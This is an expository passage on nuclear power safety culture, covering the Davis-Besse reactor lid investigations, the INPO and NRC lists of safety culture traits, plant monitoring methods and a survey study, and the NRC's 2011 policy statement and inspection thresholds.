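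GAO criticized the borrowed test, the standard of proof and the missing records, but it did not say that the decision itself was wrong, given what the NRC knew and that no accident followed. Without the records, it was impossible to tell how officials had weighed the risk. One said he had ignored the number, while others said they had relied on it. In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found no documents that supported either side.

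### What the company's investigators found

FENOC's first inquiry was mainly technical. An engineer from another of the company's plants led it. The team examined the damaged nozzles, old inspection videos and maintenance records, and interviewed staff. Two outside assessors, one from INPO, looked at management. The team attributed the damage to cracked nozzles and to a boric acid control program that had let deposits stay on the lid. Its evidence about the organization came from ordinary paperwork, such as the two "routine" entries and a procedure that used "should" in many places where it might have used "shall".

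In May 2002 the company's managers presented these findings to the NRC. *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002) summarized the cause in one sentence as inadequate inspection that had kept staff from detecting the leak early. That was accurate but did not explain why the inspections had been inadequate for so long.

Outside consultants and staff from the company's other plants took up that question in a second inquiry, which reported in August. They concluded that managers had focused on production and given nuclear safety too little attention. As evidence, according to Nuclear Engineering International, they cited the plant's "shallow cause analyses", fixes that treated symptoms or postponed the real work, and a failure to see that separate events were connected. NRC officials were harsher. They told the company that it had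 treated cracked nozzles as impossible, which they called "complete denial".

### The NRC's task force

The NRC also investigated itself. A task force of NRC staff, with an observer from the state of Ohio, reported in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable (Howell, Hackett and colleagues, *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*). It found that the company had not given safety problems proper attention, that the NRC had not put together the information it had, and that both, along with the rest of the industry, had failed to learn from events at other plants.

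The task force used a method adapted from the IAEA. Its working notes, in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), show that members listed facts, grouped them under conclusions, and traced the conclusions to root causes. Some of the facts concern attitudes. Several people had helped clean the lid without raising any concern, a former vice president had not thought the acid important, and the plant had been counting on another five years before it had Oconee's problem.

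According to GAO, the task force members avoided the term "safety culture", though they wrote of an imbalance between production and safety and senior managers who did not ask questions. They made 51 recommendations, mostly about inspections, training and information sharing. The NRC's senior managers accepted all but two, according to the agency's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The members did not recommend that the agency find a way to assess a licensee's safety culture.

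### GAO's case for assessing culture

GAO thought this a serious omission. It reviewed documents and interviewed NRC staff between November 2002 and May 2004, but did not investigate FirstEnergy, because prosecutors were already doing so. Its evidence about the plant's culture therefore came largely from what the NRC had found after March 2002. The company had often restarted the reactor with known leaks. Staff had removed only as much acid from the lid as the schedule allowed. The company had sent a man without a respirator to repair an air conditioner, although he had said he was worried about breathing in boric acid.

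These are better evidence than general remarks about complacency because each involves a choice between safety and something else. But NRC staff collected them with hindsight, and nobody checked how often plants with undamaged lids had restarted with small leaks.

GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to assess safety culture and use it as an early warning. The agency refused, saying that such judgments were subjective and that examining how a company organized itself came close to managing it. In 1998 the commissioners had chosen to judge managers only by a plant's results, and Davis-Besse's had been rated green until the hole was found. The NRC changed its oversight within a few years.

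### The safety culture evaluation of 2003

FirstEnergy had meanwhile promised the NRC an independent evaluation of the plant's safety culture. Consultants from Performance, Safety, and Health Associates carried it out in February 2003 and published it that April as *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*. They used a method that researchers had developed with NRC support in 1991, years before the commissioners decided against assessing management directly.

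The consultants looked for five characteristics from INSAG-15: safety is a clearly recognized value, accountability for it is clear, it is part of every activity, leaders have a process for promoting it, and the organization learns from experience. They interviewed 88 people, observed more than 50 meetings and other activities, and received survey answers from 661 of the plant's 830 permanent staff. Using several methods let them compare what people said with how those people acted.

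The consultants concluded that none of the five characteristics was yet clearly evident. The survey alone would have given a more positive result, because staff on the whole believed the organization valued attention to safety. But managers believed it more than their staff did, a gap the consultants had not usually seen at other nuclear plants. Many employees said they still heard mixed messages about safety and production. Some reported pressure to do quicker or less complete work than they would have liked, such as tightening and testing a valve instead of repacking it.

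The consultants observed that junior staff rarely volunteered information or questioned an assumption in meetings with senior managers, but talked more freely when the senior managers were away. Senior managers told the consultants that the managers below them did not know how to make decisions. Senior managers also believed that they had accepted responsibility for the damaged lid, but many staff disagreed and pointed out that some of those involved had simply moved to other jobs in the company.

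Many employees said that they had never found it hard to raise safety concerns. The company was working hard to create a safety-conscious work environment, in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, but the consultants found that even senior executives confused this with safety culture as a whole. The difference mattered at Davis-Besse because people had reported the acid, the rust and the clogged filters, but nobody connected these reports and insisted on an answer.

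The evaluation is weaker evidence about the 1990s. When the consultants visited, the plant had been shut for a year. Many managers were new, and staff had been working up to 72 hours a week for months. Some of what the consultants measured, such as confusion about who was responsible for what, may have resulted from the crisis. They called their work a snapshot but argued that cultural beliefs do not change quickly. If they were right, some of what they found predated the shutdown, though they could not say which parts.

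### Restart and punishment

INPO also missed the problem. It keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether its teams overlooked the acid or saw it and thought it harmless. In 2004 INPO published its principles for a strong safety culture.

The NRC sent inspectors to the plant on 12 March 2002 and told FirstEnergy the next day that it could not restart the reactor without the agency's approval. A special panel drew up the conditions, which required FirstEnergy to replace the lid, correct the programs that had failed and show that its staff were ready to run the plant. FirstEnergy also replaced the plant's management. Safety culture was one of the last issues settled. In a company survey of November 2003, about 17 per cent of workers still thought that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems.

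The NRC allowed the restart in March 2004, by which time the shutdown had cost about $640 million. The agency required FirstEnergy to pay for outside assessments every year for five years, including one of safety culture. Inspectors reviewed 20 independent assessments in all, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. In 2009 the NRC declared itself satisfied and ended the extra oversight.

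The NRC had fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution. It conceded that the government could prove that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001 when they argued that the plant was safe to run past December. The NRC had therefore relied partly on false statements when it considered delaying the shutdown, although GAO thought the agency should have checked more for itself.

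Prosecutors charged three people with concealing information and making false statements. Jurors convicted two of them, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and acquitted the third. Both men received three years' probation and fines of a few thousand dollars, and an appeals court upheld their convictions in 2010. The NRC had also banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years, but its own licensing board overturned the ban. The board found that the agency had not shown, even on the balance of probabilities, that Geisen knew his information was false, although a jury had found him guilty under the stricter criminal standard.

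### Culture, or rules and knowledge?

GAO's three professors named human error as the root cause, without mentioning culture. They meant that people had relied on simplified assumptions and failed to understand the clues that contradicted them. This suggests an alternative to the cultural explanation, in which staff at Davis-Besse may have been ordinary engineers working with weak inspection rules and mistaken science.

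Much of the record supports it. The NRC's leak limit, set in 1973 to suit the instruments of the time, was 40 times the leak that accompanied the hole. Its inspection rules did not require anyone to remove the insulation and look at every nozzle. NRC staff shared the plant's belief that boric acid on a hot lid would be dry and harmless. In 1993 the industry's engineers had calculated that a leaking nozzle would take at least six years to endanger a lid, and they expected staff to notice the deposits long before then. An earlier ranking had put nozzle 3 in the group of Davis-Besse nozzles least likely to crack.

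The NRC had also made itself less likely to notice the warnings, for reasons unrelated to FirstEnergy's values. In 1999 it closed the office that studied operating experience. Inspectors had rarely had time to use its procedure for inspecting boric acid programs, and in 2000 the agency dropped it. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refuelling did not know about the agency's notices on boric acid.

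But better information was available. After two plants found corroded lids in 1987, an industry study concluded that concentrated boric acid could corrode up to four inches of steel a year. The same year, at a plant in Arkansas, a leak less than a tenth as large as the one at nozzle 3 made a hole three-quarters of an inch deep in under six months. French operators inspected their nozzles at every refuelling and replaced lids when they found signs of cracking. In 1999 the NRC cited Davis-Besse itself because boric acid had corroded bolts on a valve.

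The reassuring calculation of 1993 also assumed that staff would look at the lid at every refuelling, which Davis-Besse had promised to do. In 1994 the plant decided that this commitment no longer needed separate tracking, partly because staff wrongly believed that the reactor's maker had dropped the need for special inspections. Missing knowledge can explain why engineers thought dry acid was safe, but not why they never made sure that the acid was dry or why they recorded a dirty lid as clean.

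The six other Babcock & Wilcox reactors are a rough comparison. They had the same design, the same regulator and much the same technical advice. All six also had leaking nozzles, but their leaks stayed small and none lost steel on this scale. FENOC said the difference was that the cracks at Davis-Besse were longer and went unnoticed for longer. This suggests a local cause, which might have been culture, the small openings or bad luck, though at least one of the other plants had also been slow to enlarge its openings.

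Weak rules and mistaken science therefore explain well why the NRC missed the hole, but not as well why FirstEnergy did. The company's own procedures, properly followed, should have led staff to clean the lid and inspect what was underneath. Poor safety culture better explains the company's failure, although a tight schedule and an inexperienced engineer with little supervision would account for much of what happened in 2000.

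After 2002 the NRC required plants to inspect their lids for leaks and test the nozzles for cracks. During a refuelling shutdown that began on 28 February 2010, these inspections found flaws in 24 nozzles on Davis-Besse's replacement lid, which had cracked much sooner than expected. This time the acid had done no structural damage, and the NRC told FirstEnergy to replace the lid again in 2011. The stricter rules had worked as intended, but the company had also spent years under orders to improve its safety culture, so the early discovery does not show whether the earlier rules or the company's safety culture had been the main weakness before.

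## The industry's list of traits, from 2004 to the shared version of 2012

After Davis-Besse, INPO and the NRC separately wrote down what a good safety culture consists of, and for several years US plants had two official lists to follow.

### Two lists for the same plants

INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* came first, in 2004. An industry advisory group drew up eight principles, with more specific attributes under each. In an organization that follows them, everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety, leaders demonstrate commitment to it, trust permeates the organization, and decisions reflect safety first. Its staff recognize nuclear technology as special and unique and cultivate a questioning attitude. The organization also embraces learning and constantly examines nuclear safety.

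The NRC needed a list its inspectors could use, so its working group read industry and international documents and kept only what was unambiguous, within the agency's powers and visible to inspectors using their existing methods. The NRC's *Safety Culture Components for January 18, 2006 Public Meeting* (2006) lists 13 draft components, including work control, resources, the corrective action program and preventing retaliation. The group borrowed some of INPO's wording, but none of the 13 components is about trust, probably because an inspector would struggle to observe it.

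The two lists covered mostly the same ideas but grouped them under different headings. For example, the NRC's draft put adequate procedures under "resources", while one plant that used INPO's list filed faulty procedures under the principle that nuclear technology is special and unique. Managers who wanted to know whether procedures were a growing problem had to look in two places, under headings with no obvious connection. INPO later acknowledged that the two sets of terms had confused plants about the essential elements of a healthy safety culture.

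### The workshop of February 2010

The NRC's commissioners had meanwhile asked for a policy that would cover everyone the agency regulates, including hospitals and firms that use radioactive sources to inspect welds. From 2 to 4 February 2010 the agency brought together panelists from these fields, the power industry, INPO and the public to agree on a definition and a short list of traits. The NRC's handout, *Developing Common Safety Culture Principles/Characteristics/Traits*, listed the agency's terms alongside those of INPO and the IAEA. The panelists had to decide only whether they could live with a wording, even if they did not think it ideal.

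The NRC (2010) published the more than one hundred ideas that the participants started from. Some came directly from INPO. Others, such as getting enough sleep before work, telling patients about the risks of a procedure, and not being a "wild cowboy" with radioactive material, clearly came from people with different jobs. The participants sorted the ideas into eight traits.

They also agreed to define nuclear safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that result when leaders and individuals collectively commit to "emphasize safety over competing goals", in order to protect people and the environment.

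INSAG's 1991 definition had made safety an "overriding priority". The new wording is weaker and easier to apply to a hospital, where the patient's treatment is also a priority. INPO adopted the definition but added that nuclear safety remained the overriding priority at commercial power plants. The new definition is also less circular than INSAG's, because an organization can be committed to safety and still miss something, but commitment is harder to observe than results.

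### From eight traits to ten

Several of INPO's principles did not become separate traits. The participants had grouped "questioning attitude" and avoiding complacency with ideas about reporting problems, and had put decision-making under leadership. The principle that nuclear technology is special and unique also had no trait of its own, and it reappeared in 2012 only as an attribute of a questioning attitude.

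NRC staff thought the list should address complacency. A few months later, an INPO survey of plant workers strongly supported making a questioning attitude a separate trait, and the NRC added it. The agency's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), which sets out expectations but is not a binding rule, therefore has nine traits.

Decision-making returned to the list of traits in December 2011, when the NRC, INPO and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, met to agree on a common vocabulary for power plants. The panelists considered it as important as the other nine traits. It is the one trait on INPO's list that the NRC's policy statement lacks. In April 2012 the panelists divided the ten traits into 40 attributes, and at two later workshops they wrote examples of each.

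INPO published the result in December 2012 as *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (INPO 12-012). WANO issued its own version in May 2013. The NRC published its edition, *Safety Culture Common Language* (NUREG-2165), in March 2014. It has the same traits and attributes as INPO's, though a few names differ. For example, INPO's "leadership accountability" is the NRC's "leadership safety values and actions".

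The shared definition is still in use. An NRC inspection procedure from 2025 quotes it unchanged, and the agency's web page for its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, last reviewed in December 2025, still carries the 2011 text. Not all other countries have adopted the American list. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation promotes its own model and survey in *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2025).

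### The ten traits

INPO defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that emphasizes safety over competing priorities. It sorts the ten traits into three groups. The table paraphrases two attributes of each trait.

| Group | Trait | Two of its attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitment | Personal accountability | People take responsibility for how they do their own work. Work groups coordinate across departments |
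| | Questioning attitude | People stop when conditions are uncertain. They plan for mistakes and hidden faults even when they expect success |
| | Safety communication | Leaders promptly explain the reasons for decisions. Staff speak candidly to auditors and regulators |
| Management commitment | Leadership accountability | Leaders spend time where the work is done. They align rewards and penalties with safety |
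| | Decision-making | People prefer prudent choices to merely allowable ones. One person answers for each safety decision |
| | Respectful work environment | People respect differing opinions. The organization resolves conflicts by fair methods |
| Management systems | Continuous learning | The plant applies lessons from events at home and elsewhere. It compares itself with other organizations |
| | Problem identification and resolution | Staff report problems at a low threshold. The plant looks for trends in the reports |
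| | Environment for raising concerns | A policy forbids retaliation. Staff can take a concern outside their chain of command |
| | Work processes | Staff keep equipment within its design margins. They follow procedures |

Leadership accountability has eight attributes, more than any other trait, and the environment for raising concerns has only two. INPO says its groups resemble INSAG's three categories of 1991, but INSAG also had questions for governments, regulators and designers, while INPO's list covers only the company that runs the plant. An assessor using it at Chernobyl would have examined the night shift and its managers, but not the people who designed the control rods, because the list has no heading for them.

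Most of the 40 attributes are hard to disagree with, and a manager could endorse them without doing anything differently. Four are more demanding because following them can change what a plant does on a given day.

### Showing that an action is safe

Under INPO's attribute "conservative bias", people must determine that a proposed action is safe before they proceed, instead of proceeding unless it is found to be unsafe. The NRC's draft of January 2006 had nearly the same rule.

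Suppose a backup pump vibrates more than usual during a test, and the engineers cannot tell whether its bearing is sound or cracked. The plant keeps running if the rule is that somebody has to prove the pump is unsafe, but if somebody has to show that it is safe, the engineers take the bearing apart or find another test. The choice of rule makes no difference when the engineers can establish the bearing's condition, because under either rule they would repair a cracked bearing and keep the plant running with a sound one. Early warnings are usually inconclusive, though, so the choice still matters in many of the important cases.

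Davis-Besse in late 2001 was such a case, because nobody could prove or rule out a leak while the reactor was running. Under INPO's attribute, FirstEnergy would have had to show that its nozzles were sound, and it could not do that for those at the centre of the lid with its old inspection videos. The preference for prudent choices over merely allowable ones would also have applied, because the plant's unexplained leakage had always been within the legal limit.

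INPO specifies who has to produce the evidence but not how much is enough, so people can still argue about how good it is. FirstEnergy had a risk calculation that seemed to show the plant was safe, and a determined management could have offered it as the required demonstration. Stopping is also not automatically safe, because a shutdown puts stress on equipment.

### A low threshold for reports

INPO wants staff to record even minor problems in the corrective action program. If staff report every sticking valve, for example, an engineer may notice that six came from one supplier and suspect a bad batch, which would be hard to infer from a single valve.

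A low threshold for reporting gives a plant more reports to rank and evaluate, and staff who see their reports sit in a queue will write fewer of them. In its 2006 draft, the NRC therefore called for backlogs small enough that the plant could still deal promptly with anything important. A low threshold also does not help much if the reports are poorly evaluated. Staff at Davis-Besse reported the acid on the lid in 2000 but ranked the reports "routine".

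It also makes the numbers harder to interpret, because a rising count may only mean that staff have become more willing to report, as INSAG warned in 2002.

### Rewards that match the policy

INPO asks leaders to ensure that incentives, sanctions and rewards reinforce safety as the overriding priority. The NRC explained why in 2011, warning that some bonus schemes could work against safe decisions.

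Suppose a plant pays everyone a bonus if refuelling takes no more than 25 days. On day 24, a technician notices a stain under a flange. She knows that reporting it may cost all her colleagues money, whatever the plant's safety policy says. Managers could fix this by not counting days spent on newly discovered safety problems. They could also pay people for each report, but they would get many trivial ones. A bonus for having few incidents would give staff a reason to keep quiet.

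At a late-2010 meeting of an NRC advisory committee, one member, Harold Ray, pointed out that performance goals set for the organization can have the same effect as rewards. A supervisor who hears every morning that he is behind schedule learns that his managers care about the schedule, even if he gets no bonus for meeting it.

### A route around the boss

Staff normally take a concern to their supervisor, who may have caused the problem or may have to explain the resulting delay. INPO therefore asks plants to have a second process, independent of line management, for raising safety issues in confidence. Many plants call it an employee concerns program. In its 2006 draft, the NRC wanted any such process to be well publicized, accessible, confidential and independent.

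In 1987, engineers reported Peach Bottom's operators to the NRC, which closed the plant. With a working internal route for raising concerns, the company might have dealt with the problem before the NRC stepped in.

Such a program is independent of the supervisor but still part of the company, so it may do little for someone whose complaint is about senior executives. The number of concerns it receives is also hard to interpret. Staff may report many concerns because they trust the program or because they have stopped trusting their supervisors, and they may report none because nothing is wrong or because they are afraid to use the program.

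### How plants use the list

In 2009, before the shared list existed, the industry started a voluntary program to monitor safety culture. NEI's guide to the program, NEI 09-07, used INPO's eight principles. Tom Houghton of NEI told the NRC's committee in 2010 that the industry had been "derelict" in not taking the lead after Davis-Besse. He wanted plants to find their own cultural problems while the regulator checked how they did it. Four plants tested the method for a year, and Mike Gaffney, a manager at one of them, Hope Creek in New Jersey, described the steps.

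A monitoring panel meets every quarter. At Hope Creek its members included the people who ran the corrective action program, quality assurance and the employee concerns program. They gathered about 65 new items a quarter, such as investigations of minor mistakes, NRC findings, and trends from supervisors' observations of crews. A single item could summarize 200 observations. The panel assigned each item to a principle and an attribute, and graded it by seriousness as a precursor, a near miss or a finding.

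Panel members then counted the items from the last four quarters, about 250 in all, and compared the total for each principle with a threshold. The thresholds differed because some kinds of minor problem are much more common than others. The panel took its conclusions to a "challenge" meeting with the plant's senior managers, who asked why an item belonged under one principle and not another. A committee with outside members reviewed the data again. Any remedies went into the corrective action program, and managers told the whole site the results.

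A plant's own panel has an advantage over inspectors because it has more data. According to Houghton, the NRC issued only about 12 findings per plant per year and might infer a cultural problem from four that shared a label. Hope Creek had about five NRC findings in a year that concerned following procedures. Its panel found many more instances that were too minor for the NRC, and these helped managers work out why people were not following the procedures. Said Abdel-Khalik, a committee member, asked whether the larger body of data generally led to the same conclusions as the inspectors' findings. An NRC official replied that four plants were too few to tell.

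Plants combine this monitoring with a broader safety culture assessment every two years, which includes a survey. In the years between, INPO evaluates the plant, including its culture. Rank affects survey answers. In the surveys behind *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, managers almost always rated the culture more highly than the people who worked for them. The consultants at Davis-Besse in 2003 had treated such a gap as unusual. If the gap is nearly universal, only its size is informative about a particular plant.

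Gaffney said that assigning items to attributes was the hardest part of the work, and INPO had never designed its attributes for counting. Warren (2015), in *Safety Culture Monitoring*, proposed a more formal way to judge a plant from such data, using decision analysis that weighs several criteria at once. Any such method still depends on how the items are coded.

### A worked example

A hypothetical plant's panel codes reports using the 40 attributes of the shared list. It coded 240 reports over the past four quarters and has 64 in the latest quarter. If nothing has changed, each attribute should receive about the same share of reports as before. The panel looks into any attribute that gets more than twice its expected number of reports.

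| Attribute | Past four quarters | Expected this quarter | First coding | After the challenge meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure adherence | 24 | 6.4 | 13 | 8 |
| Documentation | 8 | 2.1 | 2 | 7 |
| The other 38 attributes | 208 | 55.5 | 49 | 49 |
| Total | 240 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

On the first coding, reports about procedure adherence have doubled. If each report still had a 10 per cent chance of concerning adherence, the plant would get 13 or more such reports in only about 1 quarter in 100. The panel drafts a conclusion that staff have become careless about procedures and need retraining.

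An isolated spike is a reason to read the reports, but it is not yet a trend. The panel is watching 40 attributes. If each had a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in a given quarter, at least one would jump in about a third of all quarters (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33), even at a plant where nothing had changed.

At the challenge meeting, the maintenance manager reads all 13 reports. In five of them, the mechanic departed from the procedure because it described a valve the plant had replaced in the spring. The panel agrees that these five belong under documentation, since INPO expects a plant to keep its documents accurate and up to date. That leaves eight reports about adherence, and chance would produce eight or more in about 3 in 10 quarters. Documentation now has seven reports, which chance would produce in about 1 in 200 quarters.

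The panel therefore reports that the plant is failing to update its procedures after changing its equipment. The remedy is to revise the procedures and find out why nobody did so in the spring. Retraining the mechanics would not have fixed the problem. Changing five labels on the same reports shifted the blame from the workshop to the office, so the people who assign the labels need somebody to challenge them.

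### Do the traits track performance?

In the summer of 2010 INPO surveyed workers at nearly every US nuclear plant, with funding from NEI and advice from the NRC. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the answers with the plants' records. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC and Koves for INPO, so the bodies that wrote the list were also testing the idea behind it. Idaho National Laboratory checked INPO's early analyses.

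A contractor emailed 6,333 randomly chosen workers and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, an average of 46 per site. The survey had 110 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They found nine such groups, called factors, in half of the responses, cut the survey to 60 statements, and confirmed the pattern in the other half.

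The factors were management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility, questioning attitude, communication, personal responsibility, priority for safety, and training quality. These resemble the traits but don't match them exactly. For example, respect and continuous learning are separate traits, but both became part of management commitment. The factors also overlapped heavily. Plants' scores for management commitment correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with their overall scores. Valerie Barnes told the NRC's committee that safety culture behaved like general intelligence, in that people can describe its parts but the parts mostly rise and fall together. This suggests that a survey is better at measuring a plant's overall safety culture than at identifying which trait is weak.

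The study then correlated each site's average score with its performance in 2010 and 2011. A negative correlation means that plants with higher scores tended to have fewer problems. An asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than one time in 20 if there were no real link.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
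| Inspection findings that the NRC linked to culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The study compared 11 measures with the overall score in each of two years, giving 22 correlations. Of these, 13 were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one, and all but one were negative. The measures overlap, so the correlations are not independent, but the pattern is too consistent to be due to chance. The correlations are about as large as those found between safety culture and accidents in other industries.

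The correlations are also modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the survey scores account for about 14 per cent of the variation in scrams in 2010 and 7 per cent in 2011. Morrow and colleagues got higher figures, from 23 to 52 per cent for most measures in 2010, by fitting all nine factors at once. With only 63 sites, some of that improvement comes from fitting chance patterns in the data. The usual correction for this lowers the figure for scrams in 2010 from 24 per cent to 12.

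Some of the detailed results from 2010 did not hold in 2011. Training quality had the strongest correlation with scrams in 2010, at −0.46, but almost none in 2011, at −0.09. A questioning attitude was more consistent, correlating with allegations at −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Personal responsibility had little correlation with most of the measures. Its average score was 6.54 out of 7 because nearly everyone agreed strongly with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and answers that vary so little cannot distinguish one plant from another.

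Members of the NRC's committee had raised doubts when they saw early results in 2010. Dennis Bley, who chaired the meeting, worried that workers who chose to respond might differ from the rest, and Koves called this a valid concern. Bley also suspected that almost every plant had no scrams at all, so that one or two bad plants could have produced the correlation. The published figures partly allay that suspicion, since sites averaged about one unplanned scram per 7,000 hours of operation in 2010, with a range from zero to just over five. Another member, Mario Bonaca, recalled looking for such a link years earlier and not finding one. Koves said that INPO had also once found nothing with a different survey, which he attributed to how it had analysed the data. He may be right, but people are more likely to look for flaws in an analysis when they dislike its result.

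The study cannot show that a better culture causes better performance, as its authors acknowledge. Workers answered in the middle of 2010, and those whose reactor had already had two scrams that year had good reason to give their managers low marks. The 2011 results do not settle the question either, even though the survey came first, because a badly run plant often stays badly run and the study did not adjust those results for how each plant had performed before. Old equipment or a shortage of money could have caused both the low scores in 2010 and the scrams in 2011.

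A better test, which the study recommended, would repeat the survey for several years and check whether changes in a plant's score come before changes in its performance. Researchers have since examined the same relationship in US nuclear waste clean-up, and King and Hammond's *Interpretive Guide* (2023) explains that work to the contractors who run the sites. Waste sites have no reactors to trip, so even a clear result there would not answer the question about scrams.

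## The US regulator's 2011 policy statement and its use in inspections

The NRC published its safety culture policy statement on 14 June 2011. In it, the agency said it expected everyone who performs or oversees regulated work to "establish and maintain a positive safety culture", in proportion to the hazards of the work and the complexity of the organization. The statement lists nine traits of such a culture but makes none of them compulsory. At power plants, NRC inspectors look for signs of weak culture under a separate system, which the agency reduced in 2026.

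### Whom the statement covers

The NRC addressed the statement to nuclear plants, fuel factories, and the hospitals and industrial firms that use radioactive material. It also addressed suppliers of safety-related parts and anyone applying for a licence, certificate or permit. The statement therefore covers some equipment designers and manufacturers, which INPO's list of traits leaves out.

According to the NRC, it had issued two narrower statements earlier, one in 1989, after Peach Bottom, on how staff should run a power plant, and another in 1996 on workers' freedom to raise concerns. In 2008 the commissioners asked for a broader policy that would also cover security, because several plants had broken the security rules imposed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the best-known case, guards had slept on shift in a "ready room". The NRC considered a separate statement on security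 culture but settled on one statement covering both safety and security. It left the word "security" out of the definition because commenters thought it would confuse many licensees, particularly users of radioactive material.

Not everyone saw a need for a new statement. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, took no position. It said the existing statement's instruction that reactor operators not be drunk or asleep in the control room seemed fairly obvious, but it thought looking for cultural problems could still be useful.

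### An expectation instead of a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, a policy statement does not have the force of a regulation. The NRC can use one to guide its own staff and to tell others what it expects, but it cannot penalize a company for falling short. It also cannot make the Agreement States, which oversee users of radioactive material within their borders, adopt the policy. The NRC explained this in September 2010 because some commenters had misunderstood it. One theme in the comments was how the agency planned to enforce the policy, and one commenter called a policy statement "largely inadequate" for setting broad standards of performance.

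The NRC said that a policy statement was a suitable way to address matters of particular importance to it, and acknowledged that the organizations it regulates differ greatly. A binding rule would have needed a compliance test that applied to both reactor operators and hospitals. The agency had also objected to judging safety culture at all when GAO recommended doing so after Davis-Besse.

Proof would also have been difficult. To fine a company for lacking a questioning attitude, the NRC would have had to show what the company's staff were thinking. It had tried to show this for one person, David Geisen, and failed to convince its own licensing board.

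The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, thought the agency had avoided its job. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, a post on the group's blog, Lochbaum (2014) wrote that the NRC had called positive safety cultures "swell" and important without requiring anyone to have one. He argued that the agency considered a plant with none of the nine traits as acceptable as a plant with all nine.

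The usual reply is that a government can inspect the results of a culture even though it cannot legislate the culture itself. For example, the law already requires plants to follow their safety procedures and correct the problems they find, and it forbids them from punishing workers who raise concerns. A plant with none of the nine traits would soon break some of these rules, so Lochbaum overstated his case. But the attitudes that lead to a violation may be present long before it happens, and the leak rate at Davis-Besse stayed within its legal limit for years. Inspecting results can substitute for regulating culture only if inspectors notice small failures early and see what they have in common.

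### From a finding to a cross-cutting issue

The Reactor Oversight Process replaced a rating system that many people considered inconsistent and highly subjective. In August 2004, a few months after GAO's recommendation, the Commission told staff to add safety culture to the process. They did so in 2006, five years before the policy statement. The inspection scheme and the policy statement share a vocabulary but have little else in common, and the NRC stated in a 2011 brochure that the nine traits "were not developed for inspection purposes".

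At least two resident inspectors work at each plant, and specialists visit from regional offices. When inspectors see that a company has failed to meet a requirement or standard, they ask whether the company could have foreseen and prevented the failure, and then whether the problem is more than minor. If both are true, they record a finding and rate its importance as green (very low), white, yellow or red (high).

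Next, inspectors ask which part of the plant's culture contributed most. Until May 2026 they chose from 23 cross-cutting aspects, such as how well staff identify problems, grouped into three areas: human performance (14), problem identification and resolution (six), and the safety-conscious work environment (three). They now name only the area.

Twice a year the NRC counts the findings in each area from the previous 12 months. If an area has enough findings, the NRC tells the company that it has a cross-cutting theme. If the theme persists, the NRC opens a cross-cutting issue, a formal notice that it is concerned. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, sets the current thresholds.

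| Area | What makes a theme | When the NRC opens an issue |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | At least 20 findings in 12 months | At the third assessment in a row |
| Problem identification and resolution | At least 12 findings in 12 months | At the third assessment in a row |
| Safety-conscious work environment | Within 18 months, one finding that affected more than one person, a chilling effect letter, or a serious enforcement case over discrimination | At the fourth assessment in a row, unless the company has made enough progress |

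The first two thresholds are higher than they look because a site must reach them in three assessments in a row. Each assessment covers 12 months and overlaps the previous one by six, so the three span two years. The first and third periods do not overlap, and each must contain 20 findings, so the NRC cannot open an issue in human performance until a site has had at least 40 such findings in two years. In 2010 an industry representative put the average at about 12 findings of all kinds per plant per year.

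The NRC does not fine a company for an issue, but inspectors follow up on it. If the NRC raises the same issue in its next assessment letter, it may ask for a written response, a meeting, or an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture. If that fails, senior NRC officials can meet the company's board, as INPO's president did in the Peach Bottom case.

A single serious finding can lead to a culture assessment much sooner. The NRC places each plant in one of five columns according to the colours of its findings and its performance indicators, which are statistics the company reports. A yellow result puts a plant in column 3, where the company has to work out whether its culture was a significant cause. If NRC inspectors find a cultural cause that the company missed, the agency may ask for an independent assessment, which staff from the company's other plants can carry out. Two yellows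 or one red put the plant in column 4. The NRC then expects people from outside the company to assess its culture, and NRC inspectors either do their own assessment or check the outsiders' work. The NRC orders a plant in column 5 to shut down.

NRC managers also consider INPO's conclusions when they review a plant each year, but do not mention them in their letters to the company.

### Two green findings at Palisades

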